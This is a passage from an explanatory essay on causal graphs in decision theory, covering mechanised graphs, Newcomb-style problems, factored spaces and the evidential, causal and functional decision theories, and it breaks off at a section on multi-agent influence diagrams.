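In general, going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Going right is best if p and q are both above one half, or both below it. If either is exactly one half, the two directions are equally good. Since the best rule can depend on both numbers, the mechanised graph has arrows from the slipping mechanism and the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. The ordinary arrows run the other way, from the decision to the mouse's position and from the position to the utility.

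The same experiments show what the mouse cares about. If somebody makes the cheese equally easy to get from every square, the mouse stops adjusting its rule to how slippery the ice is, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

### Changes that come before or after the choice of rule

Suppose somebody permanently moves the cheese to the mostly-left arrangement and the mouse learns about this. The mouse switches to going left and succeeds 70% of the time. If somebody makes the same change for a single round without warning, the mouse still goes right and has a 30% chance of success. In a mechanised graph, the lasting change that the agents know about when they choose their rules is an intervention on a mechanism. The unannounced change is an intervention on an ordinary variable after the agents have chosen. Hammond and colleagues call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions.

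They apply the distinction to a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university, which costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy worker 2. A job is worth 5 to the worker. The firm can see only whether the worker went to university. It gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. In one equilibrium (a pair of rules that are best responses to each other), nobody goes to university, and the firm hires every worker but would reject one who had gone.

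Suppose somebody forces the worker to go to university. If the firm has already chosen its rule, the worker gets no job and bears an average cost of 1.5, for an expected payoff of −1.5. If the firm learns of this before choosing its rule, the degree carries no information about temperament. Hiring a random worker is worth 0.5 to the firm and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so it hires the graduate, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

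Setting a rule also differs from learning that an agent follows it. Hammond and colleagues imagine a lottery that sends half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament. No equilibrium of the original game contains this rule, so the model gives no prediction for what would follow from observing it. One can still impose the rule, in which case the firm hires everybody and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

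In practice, some agents often see a change that others don't. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, handle this by applying changes in stages and fixing each agent's rule once that agent has seen every change it will see. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner serves one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one cooperates, that prisoner serves five years and the other goes free. Suppose the sentence for mutual cooperation is now reduced to zero, but only Alice knows this. She now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while Bob still sees only mutual defection. If Alice picks between her two acts at random and Bob defects, the expected total prison time rises from 4 years to 4.5, even though the change made one outcome better and none worse.

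A commitment is an intervention on one's own rule that others see before choosing theirs. In a game that Mishra and colleagues borrow, the leader has two acts, T and B, and T is better than B whatever the follower does. The only equilibrium gives the leader 2, but if the leader commits to B, the follower switches acts and the leader gets 3. If the leader played B without committing to it, the follower wouldn't switch, and the leader would get less than 2. So the value of B depends on whether the leader sets the act or the rule.

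### What it means to set a rule

Setting a rule has a plain meaning when a situation repeats. If an experimenter puts the mouse on the ice again and again, changing a mechanism means changing it in every round, so that the mouse can adapt. Measuring a rule means watching many rounds (strictly, infinitely many) after the learning has settled. An intervention on an ordinary variable affects a single round after the learning has settled.

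Kenton and colleagues show how to derive a mechanised graph of this kind from an unrolled one. Their example is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses an arm X of a slot machine and receives a reward U.

1. Draw two rounds, with X¹ → U¹ and X² → U², and give each of the four variables its own mechanism.
2. The program learns from experience, so add arrows from X¹ and U¹ to the second round's rule X̃².
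3. Remove X¹ and U¹ by averaging over their values. The path from the first reward mechanism Ũ¹ through U¹ to X̃² becomes a direct arrow from Ũ¹ to X̃².
4. Merge the two rules into one node X̃ and the two reward mechanisms into one node Ũ. Observing a merged node means observing its second-round version, and setting it means setting both.

The collapsed graph has an ordinary arrow from X to U and a mechanism arrow from Ũ to X̃. The mechanism arrow is shorthand for what the program learned in earlier rounds, which is why it can point from the consequence back to the choice. The graph no longer shows how long the learning took or what the program did before it had learned.

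### Predicting the rule instead of the act

MacDermott and colleagues remove the cycle between act and prediction in the transparent Newcomb problem by letting the predictor's mechanism depend on the agent's rule. The arrows then run from the rule to the predictor's mechanism, to the prediction, and to the act. Another arrow runs directly from the rule to the act, and no arrow leads back from the act.

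The predictor now predicts only what the rule f prescribes for an agent who sees a full box, so the earlier equation for announced predictions, P = f(P), becomes P = f(full). If the predictor gets this right 99% of the time, each of the four deterministic rules has a definite expected value.

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Chance that the box is full | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
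| Take one | Take one | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | 1% | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | 1% | $11,000 |

The third row is the contrarian agent, for which the original equations had no solution. The agent now finds an empty box 99% of the time and takes only that box, leaving the $1,000 behind. The predictor is right about the contrarian's rule 99% of the time, but its forecast is still wrong every time if read as a forecast of the act. The repair makes the problem consistent by making the predictor accurate about the rule instead of the act.

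Sometimes the split only moves the cycle to the level of mechanisms. In Newcomb's original problem the agent can't see into the opaque box, so its best rule may depend on how the predictor works. The graph then needs arrows in both directions between the rule and the predictor's mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues draw only the arrow from the rule to the mechanism. That is enough to compute the consequences of each rule, because setting a rule cuts any arrows into it. But someone who wants to predict which rule the agent will adopt still has to deal with the cycle.

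### What the split gives up

Much work on causality assumes that mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one doesn't change the others and knowing one gives no information about another. In the standard example, countries differ in altitude, but the law relating altitude to air temperature is the same everywhere. A mouse that adapts violates this assumption, because its decision rule changes when the cheese moves. If you recorded the mouse's behaviour while the cheese was mostly on the right and assumed that it would behave the same way after the cheese moved, you would predict a success rate of 30%, but the actual rate is 70%. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods built on independent mechanisms don't apply to an agent's decision rule, or to mechanisms that are strategically relevant to one. They name sociological data and data from reinforcement learning agents in training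 as likely cases.

The modeller also has to specify how one would set and measure each mechanism. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat carries on as before, so its mechanism doesn't respond to the heater's. But if the change comes before the thermostat is designed, and the designers know about it, they would build the thermostat differently, so its mechanism does respond. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for machine learning. A policy frozen after training doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects, but training with those effects would have produced a different policy.

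Which variable counts as the decision depends on what else is in the graph. Kenton and colleagues consider a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision that aims at correct readings. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. These labels are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism means different things in different graphs. It is the way workers turn blueprints into thermometers when the blueprint is included, and which thermometers get built when it is not.

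Drawing a rule as an ordinary variable can also mislead. Langlois and Everitt studied agents whose actions a human can override, and drew an information arrow from the override to the agent's rule. A reader could easily think this means the agent sees the override before it acts. Kenton and colleagues redraw the graph with an arrow from the override's mechanism to the agent's rule. In the new graph, the agent knows how overriding works but does not see whether it happens on a given occasion.

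### Splitting by level of description

A policy is also a summary of something more detailed, such as the code of a program or the state of a brain. Someone who simulates Newcomb's problem atom by atom sees the box filled first and the choice made later. But how the predictor fills the box depends on what kind of agent those atoms make up. Ideally, the coarse fact "this agent takes one box" would come before the predictor fills the box, and the detailed physical act would come after.

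Causal graphs make it difficult to put the policy before the code. The policy summarizes the code, but the code determines the policy, so the natural arrow runs from the code to the policy. If one draws the policy first anyway, somebody could add a second copy of it downstream of the code, and nothing in the graph would explain why the two copies have different positions.

There is also a formal obstacle, which *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates with a list of numbers, their average, and a noisy measurement of the average. The same argument applies to an agent's code, its policy, and a noisy prediction based on the policy. Given the policy, the prediction is independent of the code. The code determines the policy, so the prediction is also independent of the policy given the code. Any causal graph in which d-separation implies both of these independences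 also makes the prediction independent of the code and policy together, which is false. So no causal graph over these three variables has exactly the right independences.

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) proposed replacing the graph with a set of possible worlds written as a product of factors. Garrabrant and colleagues later restated the idea in terms of random variables. A factored space is a finite set Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ, and a distribution factorises over it if the factors are independent. Every variable is a function on Ω, so a coarse variable needs no special treatment. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. A variable X comes before Y if Y's history contains all of X's history, and strictly before Y if Y's history also contains other factors.

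The transparent Newcomb problem can be modeled as a space with three binary factors, which give eight possible worlds. Factor a is what the agent would do on seeing a full box, b is what it would do on seeing an empty one, and n is whether the predictor makes a mistake.

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| What the agent would do on seeing a full box | a |
| Whether the box is full | a, n |
| The whole decision rule | a, b |
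| What the agent actually does | a, b, n |

What the agent would do on seeing a full box comes strictly before the contents of the box, which come strictly before the act. The whole rule also comes before the act, but not before the contents, because the predictor ignores b. Describing the act in more detail, such as by including which hand the agent uses, adds a factor to its history, so the coarse act comes strictly before the detailed one. More generally, whatever determines a detailed variable also determines every summary of it, so a summary can never come strictly after the details, although an arrow from code to policy suggests that it does.

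Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. This is stricter than ordinary independence. If two fair coins are tossed, whether they match is independent of how the first coin lands, but both variables depend on the first toss, so they are not structurally independent. If the second coin instead lands heads 51% of the time, a match has probability 0.51 after heads on the first coin and 0.49 after tails, so the two variables are no longer independent even in the ordinary sense. The conditional version also counts factors that the condition links. Given that the coins match, the history of the first coin includes the second coin.

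The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises over the space. This extends the classical theorem for d-separation to variables that determine one another. Garrabrant had previously announced a corresponding result for finite factored sets. Giving each variable one factor for every combination of its parents' values turns any acyclic causal graph into a factored space. On the graph's own variables, structural independence then agrees with d-separation, and "strictly before" agrees with being an ancestor. The conversion doesn't always work in reverse, because some distributions have a factored space that captures exactly their independences but no acyclic graph that does. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) restates the finite theory so that it requires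 only a family of independent random variables with finitely many values, and the set of worlds need not be a product.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that X comes before Y exactly when every variable structurally independent of Y is structurally independent of X. They believe this justifies the word "time", but don't make the philosophical argument in their paper. The order depends on the choice of factors. Every distribution has a model with a single factor, and in that model no quantity that varies comes strictly before another. In the Newcomb example, the agent's response to a full box comes first because the space has a separate factor for it.

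These theorems concern independence and order, and they don't settle what it means to intervene on a coarse variable such as a policy. The hope that abstraction will untangle other loops in decision theory still motivates the work. A harder case is a pair of programs that read each other's code and cooperate because each can prove that the other will. Deriving from the theory that an abstract proof of cooperation comes before both programs run would first require specifying a space of possible worlds and the factors on which the proof depends.

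## Choosing what the agent's choice is taken to change

Once a graph has separate nodes for the act, the decision rule and the computation behind the rule, "what if I did otherwise?" has several readings. The difference could start at any of these nodes, and the agent could suppose that it learns of the difference or that it brings it about. Write D for the act, D̃ for the decision rule, U for utility and obs for what the agent has observed. In the notation of MacDermott and colleagues, the main readings are:

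- **Learning that the act is d:** E[U | D = d, obs]. This is evidential decision theory.
- **Setting the act to d:** E[U | do(D = d), obs]. This is causal decision theory.
- **Setting the rule to δ:** E[U | do(D̃ = δ)]. This is policy choice.
- **Setting what a computation outputs:** E[U | do(D̃ = δ)] again, but in a graph where D̃ stands for the output of the agent's code wherever it runs. This is the approach of timeless and functional decision theory.

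### Learning what one does

An evidential decision theorist treats each act as a piece of news and picks the one that would be the best news. If Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time, the calculation is

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

The act is evidence about the rule, and the rule is evidence about how the predictor will respond, so the act is evidence about the money. In the transparent version, the agent can already see the money, so the act is no further evidence about it. An agent who sees a full box compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, because the twin makes the same choice as the agent.

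The best argument for this reading is that people who follow it nearly always get the million dollars in Newcomb's problem. This reading also requires the least information, since one can estimate the formula by watching similar agents in the same situation.

The main objection is that an act can be a sign of something bad without causing it. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) gives the example of a gene that makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, as do 99% of those who don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum therefore lowers the risk in both groups. But suppose half the population has the gene, including 95% of the people who chew gum and 5% of those who don't. Then about 85% of the chewers die and only 15% of the others, so chewing gum is a very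 bad sign. Yet if everyone chewed gum, 48.5% would die, and if nobody did, 55% would.

The usual reply is the tickle defence. It holds that the gene can affect a deliberate choice only through something like a craving, and that an agent who notices the craving already has that evidence of the gene. Chewing gum then adds no further evidence, so an evidential theorist can chew too. But Yudkowsky points out that defenders of this argument think it also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who prefers evidential reasoning because it wins the million therefore can't use the same reply there.

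The reply also fails in a blackmail case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014). An AI system that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the system perfectly. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the system would pay, or there is a scandal and the system would refuse, and explains all this in the message. Once it arrives, paying means that there is no scandal and the system loses $100 million, while refusing means that there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. The evidential theorist pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

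Averaged over all cases, a system that would pay loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, while a system that would refuse loses only 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. An agent that conditions on its decision rule before it sees any message would therefore refuse. So the objection applies to conditioning on the act after the message arrives, but not to every kind of evidential reasoning.

### Setting the act

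The intervention do(D = d) cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act no longer carries information about the prediction. If the agent thinks the opaque box is full with probability q, then

one box: $1,000,000 × q

both boxes: $1,000,000 × q + $1,000.

On this reading, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever q is. The argument for it is that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and either way a friend who could see inside would know that taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more. The same reasoning gives the right answer in the gum case, because the comparison is then between 48.5% and 55%.

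In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued that evidential and causal decision theorists need not disagree about how to evaluate an act. Both can maximise conditional expected utility, but the evidential theorist conditions on the act occurring, while the causal theorist conditions on an intervention that produces it. Christopher Hitchcock's *Conditioning, Intervening, and Decision* (2016) extended this proposal to problems involving crystal balls and time travellers.

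Pearl represents an intervention on the act D by adding a node F that points into D, a construction that Yudkowsky reproduces. F is either "idle", which leaves D to its usual causes, or "do(d)" for some possible act d, which sets D to d. If F has no parents, conditioning on F = do(d) in the larger graph gives the same probabilities as do(D = d) in the original one.

Newcomb's predictor makes this condition doubtful. Yudkowsky explains that a node drawn without parents can still have causes. A graph can leave out the Earth's orbit, which causes the seasons, because the orbit affects the other variables, such as rain, only through the season. But a predictor who has studied you may know what will lead you to intervene. F and the prediction then have a common cause, and conditioning on F again gives an expected $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. To get the causal answer, you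 have to cut the arrows into F as well. Describing acts as interventions therefore assumes separability without justifying it.

The standard objection to causal decision theory is that its followers end up poorer. They reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. On this view, the one-boxer was lucky enough to be offered $1,001,000 and left $1,000 of it behind, while the two-boxer was usually offered only $1,000 and took all of it. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, writes that he accepted this reply for decades but now finds it self-pitying.

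Yudkowsky raises a different objection, that the causal theorist needs two graphs for one situation. After watching a thousand games, a person correctly expects the next one-boxer to find the million. When the same person plays, the intervention deletes the connection that made that expectation correct.

This can lose the agent money even if taking both boxes is right. Suppose a third option is to take both boxes and also bet $100 that the opaque box is full, with a payout of $500. If the box was full for 63% of earlier players and the agent uses this figure for q, the bet seems to be worth 0.63 × 500 − 100 = $215. But for an agent who takes both boxes against a 99% accurate predictor, the bet is worth 0.01 × 500 − 100 = −$95. To avoid the bet, the agent would have to predict its own choice while making it, and decision theorists disagree about whether an agent may do this.

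In the twin prisoner's dilemma, Soares and Fallenstein draw the twins' acts as two nodes with no causal path from one to the other. Setting one act replaces only that node's mechanism, so the other twin still cooperates with the same probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defecting is better by 1 for every p. But these sums include payoffs of 3 and 0, which neither player can get if both run the same deterministic code. A programmer who can edit one copy after the copying and before the game should still follow the calculation and make that copy defect.

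### Setting the rule

An intervention on the decision rule keeps the arrow from the rule to the predictor's mechanism. In ordinary Newcomb, the rule "take one box" therefore earns $990,000 on average and "take both" earns $11,000. Evidential decision theory gives the same values, but here the agent calculates them from the rule's causal effects.

In the transparent version, always taking both boxes again earns $11,000. (MacDermott and colleagues give the same total, but their written sum uses $1,000,000 instead of the correct $1,001,000, so it adds up to $10,990.) Taking one box on seeing the million, and both boxes otherwise, earns $990,010, as in the earlier table of rules.

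To get this result, the agent has to choose a rule instead of an act, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that it also has to leave its observation out of the calculation. If it compares rules given that the box is full, it still finds $1,000,000 for one rule and $1,001,000 for the other. MacDermott and colleagues call a decision theory "updateless" if the agent selects a rule without conditioning on what it has observed, and "updateful" if the agent selects an act and does condition on what it has observed.

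The obvious objection is that an updateless agent turns down $1,000 it can see, even though it knows that the other box is full and that taking the extra money won't empty it. Defenders reply that causal and evidential theorists would themselves sign a binding contract, if offered one before the prediction, to take only one box on seeing the million, since this raises their expected winnings by $979,010. An agent that acts as if it had signed gets the same expected winnings without a contract.

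Soares and Fallenstein apply this to another kind of blackmail. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and an AI system $150 million each, unless the system pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system would pay. After the release, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a causal agent pays. The researcher expects this and releases the virus. An agent that chooses its rule in advance refuses to pay, so the researcher doesn't release the virus.

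Now suppose the researcher predicts the system from an old copy of its source code, and the system has a chance to modify itself before the virus is released. Changing its rule now doesn't change the old copy, so policy choice no longer helps. If the system is sure that the old copy would have given in, it expects a commitment to refuse to raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it would pay almost $50 million to avoid making the commitment. Policy choice also fails for the twins if setting your rule changes only your own copy of the code, because your twin's rule stays the same and defecting is still better by 1.

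### Setting the output of a computation

Yudkowsky connects an agent with its copies by adding a node for the result of a computation. He introduces the idea with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to compute 678 × 987. Suppose you know the complete physical state of each and trust both, but you haven't done the multiplication. A reliable source tells you the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

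You should give each number a probability of one half on either screen. But the probability that the screen in Mongolia shows the first number and the screen on Neptune shows the second is 0, not one quarter. You might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the screen in Mongolia shows 669,186, but you shouldn't pay ten cents for one that wins $100 if the screens disagree.

In an ordinary causal graph, the factory that made both calculators could explain why they agree. But once you know the state of each calculator, the factory gives you no further information, so the graph would make the screens independent. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product being calculated, with an arrow to each screen. He uses the node to represent your uncertainty about arithmetic, not to claim that numbers physically affect the calculators. This uncertainty connects the two screens as uncertainty about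 a common cause would.

He then treats the agent's decision as the output of such a computation. Suppose someone copies Andy, a digital person, at 7 a.m., runs the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fills the box according to what the copy does. Andy makes his own choice at 8 a.m. In the graph, a single node for the output of Andy's decision process points to both his choice and the copy's. Timeless decision theory selects the output that leads to the best result when every instance of the process returns it. Andy therefore takes one box, the twins cooperate for a payoff of 2, and an agent refuses to pay the blackmailer with the old source code.

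Functional decision theory is a later version of the same idea. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as causal decision theory, except that it chooses a rule without conditioning on observations and replaces physical causality with logical causality. Only the second change matters for the twins. The physical and logical graphs are the same in the transparent Newcomb problem, so only the first change matters there.

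The main difficulty with this reading is knowing where to draw the arrows. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm if the opponent's version were disguised or written in another programming language. Exact copies are the easiest case. An opponent might instead do what you do 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If your decision controls the opponent's move at that rate, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the match rate is above 75%. But somebody still has to work out that the arrow and the 80% belong in the graph, and an opponent whose reasoning merely resembles yours may match you just as often without ever referring to you.

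Predictors raise a similar question because they can know the result of your computation without running it. Yudkowsky compares this to the young Gauss finding the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If the shortcut provably gives the same answer, one node can represent both calculations. If it is only very reliable, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, because changing the agent's algorithm would change the prediction, but changing the prediction would not change the algorithm. He calls this somewhat ad hoc and thinks Bayesian networks are poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematical proofs.

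Another objection is philosophical. If a deterministic program returns "one box", a world in which it returns "two boxes" is logically impossible, so it's unclear what would be true there. Yudkowsky accepts this, but replies that every deliberating agent imagines such worlds, and that a timeless agent at least doesn't know which of them are impossible until it has decided. In the causal theorist's world, two faithful copies return different answers, which the agent already knows is impossible. This is a reason to avoid the causal theorist's world, but it doesn't settle what else changes in the worlds the timeless agent imagines.

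### Six theories and three problems

MacDermott and colleagues get six decision theories by combining two options (updateful or updateless) with three (conditioning, physical intervention or logical intervention).

| Decision theory | What the agent supposes | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, box full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | It learns its act, given what it sees | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
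| Causal | It sets its act, given what it sees | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful functional | It sets its act as a logical variable, given what it sees | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | It learns its rule | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | It sets its rule physically | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | It sets its rule as a logical variable | one box | one box | cooperate |

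Whether an agent takes one box in the transparent problem depends only on whether it is updateless. In the twin problem, neither twin observes anything before choosing, so the only difference that matters is between physical intervention and the other two.

This paper seems to be the first to propose the updateful functional theory. The theory's graph reverses the arrow between rule and act, so that choosing an act logically affects the rule. The theory agrees with evidential decision theory on these three problems, but MacDermott and colleagues expect the two to differ in the blackmail case with the scandal.

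The updateless evidential theory gives the same answers as functional decision theory on all three problems and needs no logical interventions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest it is probably an adequate substitute. The two theories seem to give different answers only in cases like the one where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and some philosophers consider such cases badly defined.

### What an experiment could establish

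Each reading needs different data. To estimate the evidential formula, one can record what similar agents saw, did and earned. Assigning their acts at random would make the data unsuitable, because it would break the connection between each act and its usual causes.

A randomised trial of acts would measure what the causal formula calculates. An experimenter would tell players at random to take one box or both, without the predictor foreseeing the assignment, and the players who took both would be $1,000 richer on average. As Yudkowsky explains, the assignment only has to be unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome. A pseudo-random program is therefore good enough, but a list of random coin tosses is not if an earlier trial has already used it on the same patients. Human choice is a poor substitute because it can depend on other things that affect the outcome. For example, someone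 testing whether a wet pavement causes rain may keep putting off the experiment until the rain stops.

In the trial for policy choice, the experimenter assigns decision rules instead of acts, and the predictor examines each player after the assignment. One-boxers would average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Both trials would be sound, and a causal theorist could accept both results, but neither result shows which intervention the agent's own choice resembles.

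No comparable experiment is known for logical interventions. MacDermott and colleagues write that we can't yet say, even in principle, how a functional decision theorist could find out what it needs to know. A programmer can make an ordinary physical intervention on the shared code by writing a different program before anyone copies it. Both twins then behave differently, and pairs that cooperate get 2 each while pairs that defect get 1 each. This shows what happens to pairs with another program, but the agent wants to know what would happen if its present program had a different output. For exact copies the two answers are presumably the same. For an opponent who only reasons in a similar way, the experimenter would have to decide whether to change that opponent too, but that is what the experimenter was trying to find out.

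Yudkowsky concedes that the dispute between the theories is unfalsifiable in one respect, since it concerns the results of decisions the agent doesn't make, but he argues that timeless agents still have an advantage. A timeless agent who takes both boxes once, out of curiosity, should find the opaque box empty, as it expected. A causal agent who tries taking one box would find the million and have to explain it. The causal theorist can answer that in a fair test, an outside force would make the choice without the predictor knowing. Yudkowsky's test also doesn't separate timeless from evidential reasoning in Newcomb's problem, because both predict the same result for each act.

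### Putting the decision situation into the graph

Spohn thinks a causal theorist can take one box without appealing to logical causality. He adds a node for the agent's decision situation, which consists of an intention and the beliefs and desires that lead to it. He calls graphs with such nodes reflexive. The decision situation causes the act, but it can also have other effects, for example on the agent's facial expression once they have made up their mind.

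His clearest case is the toxin puzzle. This evening, a scientist offers you $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you sick for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you later drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, it seems you can't form the intention.

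Spohn draws two graphs of the puzzle. In the first, you decide at noon, so your decision affects only the drinking, and you should refuse. In the second, you decide before midnight, and the decision has arrows to both the scanner's reading and the drinking. If being sick is as bad as losing $500, deciding to drink is worth $9,500 and deciding not to is worth nothing. You therefore decide to drink, and the next day you carry out the decision without reconsidering it.

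He draws Newcomb's problem in the same way, with arrows from the decision situation to the prediction and to the act. Every arrow represents an ordinary cause that runs forward in time, and deciding to take one box brings about the million.

Eells had drawn a different graph, in which an unknown factor X influences both the prediction and the decision situation, and the decision situation causes the act. An agent who knows its own decision situation gets no further evidence about X from its act, so it takes both boxes. Spohn illustrates the difference with smoking. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless, someone who has the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, it would be better not to have the desire, and a rational person would neither want to smoke nor do it.

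Spohn then has to relate the reflexive graph to the ordinary one, which has no node for the decision situation. He removes that node and draws an arrow from the act to the prediction to record that the two have a common cause. The arrow points backward in time, but it doesn't represent backward causation. He then cuts all arrows into the act, as usual for a decision. If he had drawn the new arrow forward in time, from the prediction to the act, this step would have removed it and the agent would take both boxes instead of one. Spohn defends the direction he chose by saying that a common cause should count equally whether its other effect comes before or after the act.

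The obvious objection is that in Newcomb's story you learn about the boxes, deliberate and decide after the predictor has finished. Spohn replies that you may have been committed to taking one box all along, and that deliberation only reveals this. He compares this commitment to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you held before anybody asked. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, though he doesn't think it affects the toxin puzzle. The reply works best for people whose views on such problems are settled, because somebody who is undecided when the predictor looks has no commitment to detect.

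Soares and Fallenstein credit Spohn and Yudkowsky with independently discovering that a decision theorist should change the output of the agent's algorithm. But Spohn's node represents an event in one agent's mind. If each twin in a prisoner's dilemma has its own decision situation, and their shared code causes both, the graph looks like the one Eells drew, and a self-aware agent would apparently defect.

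A decision situation includes the agent's model of its situation, so the node that represents it seems to need to contain the whole graph, including itself. Spohn avoids this by using a smaller inner model, which is the ordinary graph without that node. This inner model contains everything the agent needs for the decision. The outer model adds only the agent's certainty that it is in that decision situation, and whatever follows from this.

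### Choosing a decision theory for a whole population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also puts more of the agent into the graph, but instead asks which decision theory would make people best off on average if a government could use education to make everyone follow it.

He works with structural equations and defines an agent as one setting of all their random terms. He adds two variables, D for the agent's decision theory and M for the agent's subjective model of the world. D and M together determine the act, which he calls A. He measures performance by E(U(d)), the average utility if an intervention set every agent's decision theory to d.

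An evidential agent in this framework maximises the average utility of people who take an act, and a causal agent maximises the average utility if everyone had to take it. Sjölander adds what he calls personal decision theory, in which each agent maximises its own utility under each act instead of a population average. He proves that no decision theory does better than this one, under two assumptions:

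- Each agent's model is correct about the quantities that its decision theory uses.
- The decision theory affects utility only through the act.

Under the same assumptions, causal decision theory does at least as well as any theory that makes everyone take the same act, including evidential decision theory. Suppose smoking makes 60% of people happy and 40% unhappy, and abstaining has the opposite effect on each person. If everyone follows causal decision theory, everyone smokes and 60% are happy. If everyone follows personal decision theory, each person does what suits them and all are happy.

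The proof is valid, but its result depends mostly on the first assumption. A personal agent with a correct model knows exactly what each act would do for it, while a causal agent with a correct model knows only averages, so we would expect personal agents to do better. Sjölander himself suspects that some authors have always taken causal decision theory to be about the individual agent's own utility.

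Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because a predictor may detect how somebody reasons. Sjölander draws an arrow from the decision theory to the prediction. Causal and personal agents take both boxes, and evidential agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let x be the small sum and z the large one, and let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing when people follow causal instead of evidential decision theory. The causal population is better off by x − zΔ on average, so causal decision theory wins if

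Δ < x/z.

With the usual sums, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor responds to the decision theory and is right 99% of the time about both populations, then Δ = 0.98 and the evidential population is ahead by $979,000. But a predictor could also do well by looking only at people's age and schooling, if these correlate with how people choose. Changing someone's decision theory then doesn't change the prediction, so Δ = 0 and the causal population is ahead by $1,000. To tell which theory performs better, one therefore has to know what the predictor responds to as well as how accurate it has been.

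A theory that lets the agent randomise can do better than either. For example, against a predictor who always forecasts the more likely act, an agent who takes both boxes 49% of the time always finds the million and earns $1,000,490 on average.

Sjölander's variable M is a model of the system that contains M, so the problem of self-reference arises again. This does not lead to an infinite regress, because an evidential or causal agent needs only one number from the model for each act. But Sjölander notices what he calls a touch of circularity in the evidential case, because the correct numbers depend on who takes which act, and this depends on the numbers in people's models. He answers that the model exists first and causes the act, and that reality may then match the model.

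That answer puts the causes in the right order, but it doesn't guarantee that a correct model exists. Suppose half the population follows evidential decision theory and is in poor health, with a utility of 0 whatever they do. The other half has a utility of 10 and splits evenly between two acts. If the evidential agents all choose the first act because their model gives it the higher average utility, the average for people who take it falls to 3.3, while the average for those who take the second act is 10. Their model is therefore wrong, and a model that gave the second act the higher average would be wrong for the same reason. No model they could share is correct unless it gives the two acts equal averages and the evidential agents split evenly between them. If the evidential agents are the healthy half instead, whichever act they all choose has the higher average, so there are two correct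 models and nothing determines which one they hold. The causal agent's numbers avoid this problem in the example because they describe what would happen if everyone took the act, regardless of who actually takes it.

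## Finding cycles among decision rules

Sjölander's evidential agents have trouble finding a correct model because the average result of an act depends on who else takes it. Two agents' decision rules can depend on each other in a similar way, even if the arrows between the ordinary variables form no cycle. In the job-market game, for example, these arrows all run forward in time, from the worker's degree to the firm's hiring decision. But whether a degree is worth getting depends on how the firm treats graduates, and how the firm should treat them depends on who gets degrees.

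*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduced a way to find such cycles from the diagram alone. A multi-agent influence diagram is an influence diagram in which each decision and utility belongs to one of several agents.

### When one rule matters to another

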